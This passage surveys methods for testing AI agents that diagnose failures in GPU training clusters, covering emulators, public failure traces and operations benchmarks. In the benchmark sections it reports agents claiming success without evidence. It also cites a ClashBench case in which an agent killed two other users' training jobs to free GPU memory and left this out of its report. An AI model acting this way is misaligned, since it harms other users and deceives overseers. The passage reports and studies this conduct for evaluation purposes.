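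One test of value-enhanced replay used a 577-parameter model. In a real run on two GPUs, the researchers set one element of rank 1's gradient to NaN and recorded what rank 0 received from the all-reduce. When they replayed rank 0 alone, the same parameter became NaN after the update, and every other number matched the original run exactly. With a debugger, they could inspect the bad gradient before it reached the parameter.

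They did not test whether anyone could find the remote cause from the replay. This is easy with two ranks, because if rank 0's own gradient is sound, the NaN must have come from rank 1. In a group of 64, it could have come from any of the 63 other ranks, and an agent would need recordings from those ranks from before the all-reduce. A single-rank replay suits a narrower task, such as finding which collective brought in the bad value and what it then affected.

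### PrismLLM: a few real ranks among thousands of replayed ones

PrismLLM also replays most of the cluster, but its replayed ranks communicate with the real ones over a real network. It needs at least two machines. Sandbox GPUs run the original program for the ranks of interest, and assistant GPUs replay all the other ranks. The replay requires information about what every rank in the full job does and when, which is hard to get without the full cluster. Xi and colleagues obtain it in stages.

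1. PrismLLM finds the operations and their order. A coordinator runs as many ranks as there are GPUs. When a rank reaches a collective whose other members are not running, the coordinator saves the rank's state and loads another in its place. Once every member has supplied its array, the CPU computes the result and the waiting ranks can continue. After all ranks have completed a step, PrismLLM has an execution graph with no durations.
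2. It measures the durations one slice at a time. In a job of 1,024 ranks, ranks 0 to 7 run on the sandbox GPUs while the assistant GPUs replay the other 1,016. Ranks 8 to 15 go next, and so on until every rank has had a turn.
3. It puts the slices on a common timeline. If one slice contains a send and another the matching receive, the receive cannot finish first. PrismLLM moves it later and carries the delay through the graph. In one test, leaving this stage out shortened the emulated step from 5.7 seconds to 5.13.
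4. It runs the chosen ranks against the finished graph. A replayed rank waits for the recorded duration of each computation and then joins in the real communication.

Saving and restoring an 80 GB GPU during the first stage's swapping can take more than two minutes, and a 128-GPU job needs about 10 TB of storage. Users can avoid swapping by supplying the arrays that each rank would have received from the others, so that every rank can run alone. Xi and colleagues did this in their experiments, using rules to supply the few values that control the program's flow, such as the message that rank 0 has loaded its data successfully.

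That is convenient for measuring speed but risky in a diagnosis test. If the original job had failed because rank 0 could not load its data, the other ranks would continue as if the data had loaded.

### Thousands of ranks on a few machines

Starting thousands of ranks on one or two machines is hard even if most of them do no computing, because each normally needs its own connections and memory buffers. With plain NCCL, starting 512 ranks on two machines took 756 seconds and 544.5 GB of CPU memory. With 1,024 or more, the machines ran out of memory. PrismLLM started 8,192 ranks on the same two machines in 44.3 seconds.

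It does so by creating only the process groups that include a real rank, and within them only the real ranks' immediate neighbours. In a case with 2,000 replayed ranks, this cut the number of groups from 8,617 to 82. The neighbours then have to make up for everyone who is missing. Suppose ranks 43 and 44 are real and belong to a ring all-reduce, in which each rank collects the sum for one chunk of the array. For rank 44's chunk, let $S$ be the full sum and $x_{43}$ and $x_{44}$ the contributions of the two real ranks. The replayed rank 42 sends the difference, and the real ranks add their own parts:

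$$(S - x_{43} - x_{44}) + x_{43} + x_{44} = S$$

For chunks that belong to replayed ranks, rank 42 simply supplies the finished sums in the second half of the all-reduce.

As a result, in tests of silent data corruption, the emulation would hide most of the spread that makes the fault hard to trace. If rank 43 makes an arithmetic error of $\delta$ in rank 44's chunk, the equation gives $S + \delta$, as it would on a real cluster. But an error in a replayed rank's chunk disappears, because rank 42 sends the sum prepared earlier. In a group of 1,024 with two real members, that applies to 1,022 of the 1,024 chunks.

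Timing is PrismLLM's strong point. Xi and colleagues compared it with real training on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, using three mixture-of-experts models with 235 billion to about a trillion parameters. Step time was off by 0.58% on average and 1.98% at most. Errors in peak memory stayed below 0.01%, and the emulated jobs ran out of memory where the real ones did. Individual computations on the real ranks also varied about as much as in ordinary training, so testers don't have to add artificial noise.

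The test at 8,192 ranks measured only how long emulation takes, because the real cluster had 2,048 GPUs, too few to check accuracy at that scale. A full emulation took under 80 minutes on 32 machines, which Xi and colleagues describe as less than 0.4% of the target's GPUs. But each machine has eight GPUs, so the 32 machines hold 256, or 3.1% of 8,192. The start-up test used 16 GPUs, which is under 1% of its target's.

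Using too few assistant machines reduces accuracy. When one machine hosted all the replayed ranks of a 128-rank group, an all-reduce of 32 GB took 267 milliseconds instead of 178 because the machine's own connections were saturated. An agent could easily mistake this slowdown for a network fault in the job under test. Adding assistant machines removes the bottleneck.

### The GPU that slowed to 900 MHz

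Xi and colleagues also used PrismLLM to investigate a real fault, the overheating GPU that lengthened every step of a job from 5.63 to 6.38 seconds. Its server had a cooling problem, so the GPU lowered its clock speed to 900 MHz to prevent heat damage.

The usual small health checks did not reproduce the slowdown because they didn't work the GPU hard enough for it to overheat. The engineers then used PrismLLM to run the actual training workload on pairs of the cluster's machines. On a healthy pair, each rank had the same computation, memory use and communication as in the full job, and a step took 5.70 seconds on average, compared with 6.40 seconds on a pair that included the faulty machine. After the engineers took the GPU offline, the full job returned to its normal speed.

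The emulated slowdown was 12.3%, close to the real 13.3%, but the test included the faulty machine itself. PrismLLM creates a realistic load but does not model heat, so if the engineers had replayed the same job on two healthy machines, the sandbox ranks would have run at full speed. The faulty machine also has to run sandbox ranks, because assistant GPUs wait instead of computing, and one with a cooling problem might never get hot.

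The case is good evidence that emulation can help diagnose a real cluster. An agent with access to a suspect cluster could test pairs of machines under the real workload while most of the cluster did something else. The case is weaker evidence that emulation can replace a faulty cluster, since a tester who has no overheating GPU must slow a healthy one on purpose. PrismLLM offers a simple way to do this. Xi and colleagues preview an optimisation by replacing a GPU computation with one that just spins for a chosen time. Choosing a time longer than the original computation takes would produce a straggler.

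An agent investigating such a straggler could use standard tools on the real ranks, including the PyTorch profiler and NVIDIA's hardware monitor. The replayed ranks have timings in the execution graph but no running Python program, so the agent could not compare their call stacks. Phantora provides call stacks for all ranks but no real hardware counters, so a tester has to choose between the two approaches based on the evidence the fault would leave.

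### When the agent changes the code

Most diagnoses end with a change to the program, to confirm the cause or fix it. Replayed telemetry was recorded before that change, so it may not match how the program behaves after the agent edits it.

A change that affects only timing is the easier case. Wang and colleagues tried one in RankLens, on a small job with two independent branches of computation. The original program waited for the first branch's communication to finish before starting the second branch. They moved the wait to the end so the communication could overlap with the second branch. The replay, which still used durations from the original program, predicted a 23.6% reduction in step time, but the reduction on two real GPUs was 14.75%.

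The replay correctly showed that the change would help, but it exaggerated the benefit. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to communication and computation competing on a real GPU, which slows both when they overlap. The recorded durations came from a run without that overlap, so they didn't include the slowdown. An agent could trust the replay to rank two clearly different schedules, but not to confirm that a fix had recovered all the lost speed.

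PrismLLM handles a local change by reusing the old graph of operations and measuring the durations again. Phantora doesn't need a recording of the job, so the agent can run the edited program directly.

A change to the communication itself is harder. The proposed fix for the hang at collective 812 was to stop all ranks whenever one stops. The agent could implement this as a small all-reduce in which each rank contributes 1 if it needs to stop and 0 otherwise, and every rank receives the maximum. The four emulators would handle this correct fix quite differently.

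With PyTorch's fake process group, the new all-reduce gives each rank back its own number, so the odd rank still stops, the others continue, and the fix appears to have failed. In Phantora, the all-reduce waits for every rank, but the result is junk if the number is in GPU memory, so the program could either stop or continue. RankLens can estimate how long the all-reduce would take, but it has no recorded result to put into memory because the original program never issued that operation.

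In PrismLLM, the extra all-reduce changes the graph, so the tester has to build a new graph. If the coordinator swaps all the ranks through the GPUs with their real values, the maximum is correct and the test of the fix is fair. It is quicker to supply the received values by hand, but then the tester also has to supply the stop signal, which decides the result in advance.

Wang and colleagues state that RankLens relies on the replayed program matching the original in control flow and communication. An agent can break this assumption without changing how the ranks communicate. For example, it might load a different batch of data to see whether the failure depends on the data. The rank might then take a branch that is missing from the recording, and the recorded results from its peers would still belong to the old batch.

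PrismLLM also assumes that the GPUs' workload repeats from step to step, so one step can represent them all. Xi and colleagues give the example of distillation, in which a model learns from other models called teachers. If the number of active teachers varies between steps, PrismLLM can emulate only one representative case. The workload also changes over time in mixture-of-experts training. Early in a run, uneven routing of text can lengthen a step by more than 5% and shift memory use by up to 20 GB. PrismLLM can reproduce this if the user supplies the measured imbalance.

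Intermittent faults break the assumption that the workload repeats. A graph built from a healthy step will not contain a hang that occurs once in several thousand steps. To reproduce the 812 hang, the tester would need the batch and program state from the step that failed. The tester would also have to run the odd rank for real, because a replayed rank would follow the healthy graph and reach the all-reduce on time.

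If agents are allowed to edit code, the tester needs to rerun the affected ranks with real values after each structural change. Otherwise, the test may reject a correct repair because the recording has no data for the changed code. If rerunning is too slow, it is safer to score the agent on the cause it names and the probe it proposes, and to try the fix on a small real job.

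## Public cluster traces and failure statistics as test material

A tester using a simulator or an emulator has to decide which faults to introduce and how often. Published failure counts can guide that choice because they show how common each fault is on real clusters. The raw records behind the counts could be even more useful, since the record of a single failure might serve as a test case if it includes telemetry for each rank and a confirmed cause. Operators have published plenty of counts but very few records that include both.

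### What operators have published

Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* covers two clusters used for developing language models between March and August 2023. Its job tables list 880,740 jobs with their times, GPU counts and final states. Separate files, totaling about 80 GB, hold readings such as processor load for individual servers every 15 seconds. The job tables don't name the servers that each job used, so jobs can't be matched to these readings. The state "FAILED" covers both internal and external errors, so a job stopped by a typing mistake gets the same state as one stopped by a dead GPU.

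The accompanying paper, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), does give causes of failure. The researchers extracted error messages from job logs using rules and a language model, corrected the results by hand, and counted 29 types of failure. A table in the paper lists these counts, but the released files include neither the logs nor a cause for each job.

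Alibaba released its traces mainly for research on scheduling, the problem of sharing GPUs among many jobs. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) analysed two months of work on more than 6,000 GPUs, and the matching release, *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), has tables for jobs, machines and sensor readings. A 2023 Alibaba trace describes workloads on about 1,200 machines. Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023* covers two weeks of training jobs on more than 800 machines and is meant for studying how jobs compete for the network.

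StepFun's *InfiniteHBD-Trace* records faults instead of jobs. It gives the start, end, type and anonymous server identifier of each fault on 400 servers over 348 days. It includes no telemetry, and about a quarter of the faults are labeled "Unknown Error".

Meta's two reliability studies present their data only as figures and tables. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two clusters with 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. In the other study, Salpekar and colleagues tabulate 678 interruptions to a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, sorted into 16 categories.

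The 504-GPU study *From Detection to Recovery* comes from Lablup, which makes the software that manages the cluster. Lablup collected 751 metrics every 30 seconds, producing about 126 GB of data in 55 days. It published failure tables and a few plots, but contracts prevent it from releasing the underlying data.

### Which records could become test cases

| Source | Released as data | Only in figures or tables | Telemetry for each rank | Confirmed cause for each failure |
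|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Job tables, server readings | Counts of 29 failure types | No, by server | No |
| Alibaba, 2020 and 2023 | Job and machine records | Analysis of the workloads | No | No |
| StepFun | Fault times, types and servers | Nothing further needed for a case | No | Partly |
| Kokolis and colleagues | None | Failure rates by component and month | No | No |
| Salpekar and colleagues | None | Interruptions by category | No | No |
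| *From Detection to Recovery* | None | Failure list, selected metrics | No | For some failures |
| Dong and colleagues | Profiles of 348 training configurations | Simulator comparisons | Yes | No failures included |

None of these sources meets both conditions. The dataset that Dong and colleagues released with their simulator benchmark comes closest on telemetry, with 550 GB of raw profiles that include each rank's operation timings and communication events. But the profiles come from controlled runs of working configurations, so they can only show an agent what healthy training looks like.

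Zhejiang Lab offers training logs and network traffic from a cluster of 2,000 GPUs. The data is promising, but a tester would first need to check whether the logs cover every rank and whether anyone established why the jobs failed.

Shanghai AI Lab could probably provide the most useful test material from data it has already collected. If it published the logs, the servers used and the hand-checked cause for each failed job, testers would have at least a set of server-level cases. Without those records, a tester could look for servers whose load dropped when a large job failed, which might show where the job was running but not why it failed.

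The failure causes recorded for statistics may not be accurate or specific enough for grading an agent's answers. Kokolis and colleagues attribute a failure to a hardware problem if a health check detected the problem in the job's last ten minutes or up to five minutes after it ended, but the two events may be unrelated. Salpekar and colleagues list 61 interruptions under "NCCL Watchdog Timeouts", which is a symptom with many possible causes.

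Keeping only confirmed cases would also make a test easier. For 10 of the 21 failures in Lablup's detailed analysis, NVIDIA's driver recorded an Xid code, a number that it logs when it detects a GPU error. The code identified the server and the time. The other 11 included four slowdowns and four failures of unknown cause. A tester who kept only the 10 clear cases would discard the failures where an agent might help most.

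The records also need to go back far enough to show gradual deterioration. One GPU in Lablup's cluster replaced 254 faulty rows of its memory with spare ones over about 55 days, at an increasing rate. It never raised an Xid code, and the operators replaced the GPU when its server could no longer detect it. An agent given only the last hour of telemetry could not have seen the trend.

Frequent sampling also matters because the communication delays that Deng and colleagues describe can spread across a cluster in a few hundred milliseconds. Readings taken every 15 or 30 seconds cannot show which rank slowed down first.

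One incident in *From Detection to Recovery* would make an excellent test case if its data were public. Starting a 60-server job took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The traffic on each server's storage link looked normal, and the application logs showed only a delay. Engineers from five organisations found the cause by putting their application, scheduler, network and storage records on one timeline. Together, the servers were sending so many small, scattered reads that they overloaded the storage system's file directory service.

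After the engineers split the data files by rank and changed several storage settings, the start-up time fell to less than eight minutes, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. The problem had not appeared in trials on two to four servers, so a tester could not easily recreate it on a small cluster.

### Estimating how often a large cluster fails

If devices fail independently and at a constant rate, a cluster of $N$ devices has $N$ times as many failures as one device. The average time between failures is therefore

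$$M_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{M_{\text{device}}}{N}$$

where $M_{\text{device}}$ is the average time between failures for one device. Kokolis and colleagues found that this rule matched their data well for jobs of more than 32 GPUs, up to the largest they had, at about 4,000 GPUs. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, from which the rule predicts 8.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs. The measured figure was 7.9 hours.

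Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about one every 435 days for each server. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight GPUs per server has 12,500 servers, so at this rate it would be interrupted about every 50 minutes.

Yet the same paper puts the interval at 18 minutes. It calls this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and doesn't show the calculation. An 18-minute interval would require 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, almost three times the reported rate. The figure may come from the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, which had a rate of 6.50, but Salpekar and colleagues do not say so.

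Other records give results between these two. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. The table below applies the scaling rule to each record, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Record | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Predicted interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 6.50 | 18 minutes |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, counting 21 failures | 6.1 | 19 minutes |
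| *From Detection to Recovery*, counting 14 periods of downtime | 4.0 | 29 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 2.34 | 49 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

Operators count different things, which explains part of the spread. Lablup's two rows cover the same cluster over the same 55 days, but they differ because several servers sometimes failed during one period of downtime.

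Failure rates also differ between real clusters. The two that Kokolis and colleagues studied have the same basic design, but the larger one had almost three times as many failures per server, possibly because its jobs used the GPUs more heavily. Over the year, the larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At 100,000 GPUs, the lowest rate would mean a failure every 46 minutes, and the highest a failure every 7 minutes.

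The assumption that devices are independent and identical is also doubtful. Seven servers caused all the numerical faults in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so removing a few bad machines can noticeably change the rate. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs also has to span several buildings, and the extra network layers between them can fail in ways a smaller cluster's record would not include.

Salpekar and colleagues' argument for a new training method depends heavily on the 18-minute figure. If restarting takes 10 minutes, a job that fails every 18 minutes spends only 44% of its time training. If it failed every 50 minutes, it would spend 80% of its time training with ordinary restarts, the same share they calculate for their new method with failures every 18 minutes.

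The average interval between failures affects how often faults should overlap in a diagnosis test. If failures are independent and the average interval is $M$ minutes, the chance of a second failure during the ten minutes before a watchdog timeout is $1-e^{-10/M}$, which is 18% for a 50-minute interval and 43% for an 18-minute one. Because the true interval is so uncertain, a tester should include cases with one fault and cases with two, and report their scores separately.

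### How the mix of faults changes

Faulty GPU compute used to be the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's large training job. In the table by Salpekar and colleagues, it has fallen to fourth, at 7.4%, which they attribute to fixes for particular faults and faster removal of malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory is now first, at 22.9%. Devices on PCIe, which connects a server's main processor to its GPUs and drives, have risen from a negligible share to 18.0%.

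Meta's earlier run shows a similar shift. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports that GPUs and their memory caused half of the Llama 3 failures. In the newer table, faulty GPU compute and the two kinds of GPU memory together make up about 31%, although the categories may not match exactly.

Kokolis and colleagues found that PCIe errors were among the larger contributors to failures on their research clusters, and were about four times as frequent per GPU-hour on the larger cluster as on the smaller one. The main cause of failure on the larger cluster also changed during the study, from a driver bug in late 2023 to missing file systems in spring 2024. That summer, a few servers with bad network links caused a surge in failures.

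The file-system failures became prominent after engineers added a health check for them. Kokolis and colleagues point out that new checks often seem to raise the failure rate because they reveal problems that probably already existed. A change in the mix of recorded failures can therefore reflect better monitoring as well as changes in the hardware.

Differences between companies are larger still. NVLink, which connects GPUs inside a server, accounted for 5 of Lablup's 17 recorded failures (29.4%) but only 1.7% of failures in a ByteDance fleet. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that NVLink errors made up 42.57% of GPU error codes, partly because the cluster joined pairs of GPUs with a connector that often failed. The network was the most common source of hardware faults on the platform studied in *L4* (2025), but switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's newer table.

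These percentages are not strictly comparable. The Fire-Flyer figure is a share of error codes, while Meta's is a share of interruptions. Lablup relied mainly on Xid codes, which do not cover failed network cards or PCIe connections that have slowed down.

### Setting the proportions in a test

Even within one fleet, the right proportions of failure types depend on what the tester wants to measure. In the Shanghai AI Lab counts, type errors in users' scripts account for 24% of failures but only 0.06% of the GPU time used by failed jobs, while NVLink errors account for 2% of failures and 30% of that GPU time. If a tester sampled failures by count, about a quarter of the cases would be simple programming mistakes, half of which stopped a job within 20 seconds.

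GPU time is a better guide for a test about large runs, but it is a poor measure of how hard a failure's cause was to find, because it depends only on how many GPUs the job used and how long it ran before failing.

Interruption counts have a similar problem. If 100 test cases were drawn in the proportions of Meta's newer table, only five or six would involve numerical errors or silent data corruption. At Meta, such faults often needed manual investigation, while automation handled many of the more common ones. The sample would also contain few or no stragglers, because stragglers rarely interrupt a job. Yet *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers.

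A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by including enough cases of every fault class and applying the proportions afterwards. If $a_c$ is the agent's success rate on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of failures in a particular fleet, the expected score for the fleet is

$$\text{score} = \sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 90% of GPU memory errors and 40% of all other faults. Memory errors made up 38.9% of failures in the ByteDance fleet and 11.8% in Lablup's cluster, so the agent would score 59% on the first mix and 46% on the second. Publishing the success rate for each fault class lets other operators calculate a score for their own clusters and update it when their mix of failures changes.

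Weighting cannot correct for a fault that is missing from the test. Some of the newer PCIe failures at Meta came from a firmware bug that switched drives to read-only mode. A test based only on the job's earlier history would probably not have included that fault.

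## Replaying recorded telemetry versus probing a live system

After choosing the failures, a tester decides how the agent will investigate them. The agent could search a fixed set of files, use ordinary diagnostic tools that return recorded output (snapshot replay), or work in a live environment, where it can query and change a running system.

The best-developed examples of all three designs come from cloud services, not training clusters. A cloud service such as an online shop consists of many small programs, which software called Kubernetes places on machines and restarts when they fail. Each program handles separate requests, so most of the others keep running when one fails, whereas one missing rank stops a whole training job. Agents' scores on cloud failures are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a training run, but anyone testing agents on training-run failures has to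 choose between the same designs.

### Searching a fixed set of files

OpenRCA is a well-known test that uses recorded telemetry. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), it has 335 failure cases with 68 GB of logs, metrics and request traces, and the best model in early results solved about 11% of the cases. The agent investigates by writing and running code to analyze the data (*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026).

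Recorded telemetry is easy to share, and every agent gets the same evidence. But the agent never has to decide which machine to inspect or which tool to run, because someone has already collected everything. The wording of the question can also give the agent hints. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA gives the number of root causes in all 335 cases, along with the time window. An engineer facing a hung training job isn't told how many faults there are, so after finding one, they don't know whether to keep looking.

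ITBench, a set of IT tasks from IBM and its partners, has live and recorded versions. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the live version counts a failure as repaired when its alert clears, while the recorded version has 59 tasks and grades only the diagnosis. In the 40 diagnosis scenarios that *StarHarness* (2026) uses, the agent inspects alerts, events, traces, metrics and a map of the system before submitting a structured answer.

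In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 attempts at ITBench incidents. Average recall, the share of the true causes that an agent listed, ranged from 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 75.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. The strongest predictor of failure was poor checking, as agents often declared success without good evidence. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. Recorded telemetry cannot supply that evidence, because nothing the agent does can clear a recorded alert.

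### Capturing a fault once and replaying it

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) causes each fault once on a real cluster, then tests every agent on a recording of it. Its 754 cases cover 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (11 services) and TrainTicket (41 services). Producing each case takes four steps.

1. A language model writes a plan for one fault. The plan lists the commands that will cause the fault and the signs that should follow.
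2. Software restores a four-machine Kubernetes cluster to a clean state, confirms that it is healthy, and carries out the plan.
3. A verifier checks that the fault is active, that the target has failed in the expected way, and that any intended symptom has appeared elsewhere. This matters because Kubernetes can hide a fault. If the plan bars new programs from one machine, for instance, Kubernetes may simply place them on another. The team allows up to three corrections and then drops the case. It dropped 46 of 800 plans.
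4. The team runs 12 diagnostic tools on the valid targets in the case, such as each service, machine and source file, and saves the answers. An OnlineBoutique case has 599 saved answers on average and a TrainTicket case has 1,708. Even the larger recordings average less than 9 MiB.

During the test, the agent receives a description of the symptom, the tools, and a list of permitted answers. It chooses a tool and a target, and the interface returns the saved response. Two agents that make the same query get the same response, so differences in the evidence cannot explain a difference in their scores.

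Replaying the same recorded telemetry to each agent makes small differences between agents easier to measure. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in a simple loop of tool calls and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On OnlineBoutique, accuracy was 81% in the loop and 86% in Codex, and the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 68% to 83%. If each agent had faced a fresh copy of the fault, it would have been harder to tell how much of the gap came from the agent.

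A correct diagnosis has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The eleven models in the main comparison averaged 59% on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1 scored highest on OnlineBoutique (78%) and GPT-5 on TrainTicket (68%). Slowdowns, the closest match to stragglers in a training job, were especially hard. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones but none of the hard ones, which were all performance faults. No model scored above 29% on those hard cases.

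Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had found evidence for their answers. For each case, they listed the facts that would establish the cause, allowing for more than one sufficient set. GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. It did so without complete evidence in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, or between 40% and 50% of its correct answers on each application.

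The team then read 100 such attempts by three models. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source, and in 22% it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other 5%, it had followed a valid route that the annotators had missed.

In one case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained a three-second sleep. "Artificial delay" was one of the permitted fault types, so the agent only had to pick it. A training-run test that listed possible causes would allow the same kind of guess.

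### Diagnosing and repairing a live system

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to reading logs, because the agent cannot watch how the system responds to a probe. Their benchmark has 90 problems in live Kubernetes clusters, where the agent can run any command through Kubernetes' command-line tool. The agent submits a diagnosis in its own words and then tries to repair the system. A program checks the repair, and a language model grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 samples.

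Some SREGym problems develop over time. In one, the application allows 50 milliseconds for each request and retries up to 30 times. The benchmark sends 3,000 requests per second and briefly overloads the processors. Requests then time out and retry together, which keeps the system overloaded after the initial disruption ends. Other problems combine independent faults or make several components fail from a shared cause. SREGym can also add noise by injecting two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a restarted program or dropped requests. These last two minutes and are unrelated to the main fault.

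Success varied widely with the kind of failure. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of problems taken from older benchmarks when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, its success rate was 17.9%. Clark and colleagues describe such differences as up to 40%, although this one is about 46 percentage points. One new problem made disk reads fail intermittently. In the runs Clark and colleagues examined, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk.

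Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when it was noise, much as Tencent's operators had followed the network alarm.

A live system also lets testers grade repairs, but a successful repair does not prove that the agent understood the fault. When agents in SREGym gave a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Some applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others tried different fixes until one worked. A test of diagnosis should therefore score the explanation and the repair separately.

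Fu and colleagues check repairs more strictly. In their 20 tasks, user traffic continues for three minutes after the agent stops. The benchmark then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has not damaged data or exceeded its permissions. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. For a hung training job, a comparable check would restart the job from a checkpoint and train past the step that failed.

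Live tests can also reveal side effects. *ClashBench* (2026) describes an agent that needed memory on a GPU where two other users were running training jobs. The agent killed both jobs, completed its task and passed every check, but its final report did not mention killing them. A recording could have shown the agent that the other jobs existed, but not the harm of killing them.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects by comparing each run with one in which nobody intervenes. One method left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing. The benchmark injects about sixty overlapping faults in an hour and removes each one after four to twelve minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. In one case, Claude Code found the correct repair two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair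 to take effect. This delay would not have mattered in a test on recorded telemetry.

### What live testing costs in repeatability

Injecting the same fault twice can produce different failures. Wang and colleagues note that a failure's severity, duration and reach can change with the workload, the placement of programs and any retries in progress. Two agents tested on separate runs may therefore face problems of different difficulty.

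The SREGym results show how much small live samples can vary. On the 13 new problems, Claude Code succeeded at both diagnosis and repair in 11 of 39 runs without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. Noise probably didn't make the problems easier, so the difference more likely came from chance variation between runs, including randomness in the agent's choices. A comparison of two agents on 39 live training failures could be misleading for the same reason.

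Tian and colleagues reduce the variation by generating the faults from a fixed random seed, so every agent faces the same sequence. They also record each run and score it afterwards from the recording, which makes the scoring repeatable. The runs themselves still differ because the timing of the faults drifts, and once one agent has restarted a service, its system no longer matches the others. The seed also matters, since one agent scored 7.3 out of 100 on an application under one seed and 17.0 under another.

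Live tests also need a fresh system for every attempt. Fu and colleagues found that popular sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents usually run, do not allow the privileged access that a small Kubernetes cluster needs. Instead, they used cloud machines with 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, each of which started its own cluster.

A realistic training failure may involve the network between several machines. ZenML's *Multi-Node Sandboxing and High-Fidelity Simulation Environments for Training Infrastructure-Capable AI Agents* (2026) summarises a talk by the founders of Emulated, a start-up that builds environments for training agents. They propose multi-node sandboxes with real cloud resources and say that a single container cannot adequately reproduce network failures between machines. They also mention putting a model-training pipeline inside a sandbox, which is close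 to what a test of training failures would need. They acknowledge that starting a complete copy of a large cloud service can take hours and that a sandbox still lacks live customers. They gave no measurements of how well agents trained in these sandboxes perform.

### The same hang in each design

The table shows which probes would work for a hang like the one at collective 812, where one rank returned early from a step. Files and snapshots share a column because they can hold the same evidence and differ only in how the agent accesses it.

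| Probe | Files or snapshot | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Read another rank's record of recent collectives | Yes, if the tester saved it | Yes |
| Read the odd rank's call stack | Yes, if the tester saved it during the hang | Yes, until the timeout ends the job |
| Read the source code | Yes, if the recording includes the version that ran | Yes |
| Swap a suspect machine and restart | Only if the tester tried that swap | Yes, with a spare machine |
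| Split the machines into groups and test each group | Only for the splits the tester tried | Yes |
| Rerun the failed step deterministically | Only if the tester did so in advance | Yes, if the job saved its state and data |
| Add a log line before a collective | Only if the tester ran the same change | Yes |

A recording works well for probes that only read. For call stacks, it may even be better than a live job, because the job's processes disappear when the watchdog timeout ends it. In SREGym, commands that only read the cluster's state accounted for 60% to 72% of all tool calls, and agents ran about 19 to 28 of them before first attempting a repair. If agents investigate training hangs in a similar way, a good recording could support most of the early work.

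The other probes create new evidence. *CCL-D* (2026) describes a bisection method in which an engineer uses NCCL's test programs to narrow down the suspects, as in the search for the slow link in the ring of 1,024. Each result determines which machines to test next, so whoever builds the test would have to predict every split. Log lines are even harder to predict, because an agent can add one almost anywhere in the program and print almost any value.

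Replay can also mislead an agent when a probe's result varies between runs. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the GPU machines behind one intermittent calculation error. If a stress test exposes a faulty machine 30% of the time, an agent that runs it ten times on a live system has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure ($1-0.7^{10}$). A recording of a single test returns the same result all ten times, and 70% of such recordings would show the faulty machine passing. The tester can avoid this by recording many repetitions and returning them one after another.

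### When the recording has no answer

An agent in Cloud-OpsBench gets an error or an empty result if it makes a query that the recording does not cover. But an empty result can also be real evidence. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked missing logs from a failed component, although their absence was a clue to the fault. In a training hang, an empty record of collectives from one rank could mean that the rank never reached a collective or that nobody saved its record. If nobody saved the record, an agent that reasonably assumed the rank never reached a collective might blame the wrong rank.

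Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by running every tool on the valid targets and keeping only cases in which an agent can find all the required facts. But the annotators decide which facts are required, so an agent that tries a sound approach they did not expect may still get no answer. The gaps can therefore lower scores overall and also change how agents rank, because agents that investigate as the annotators would are not affected.

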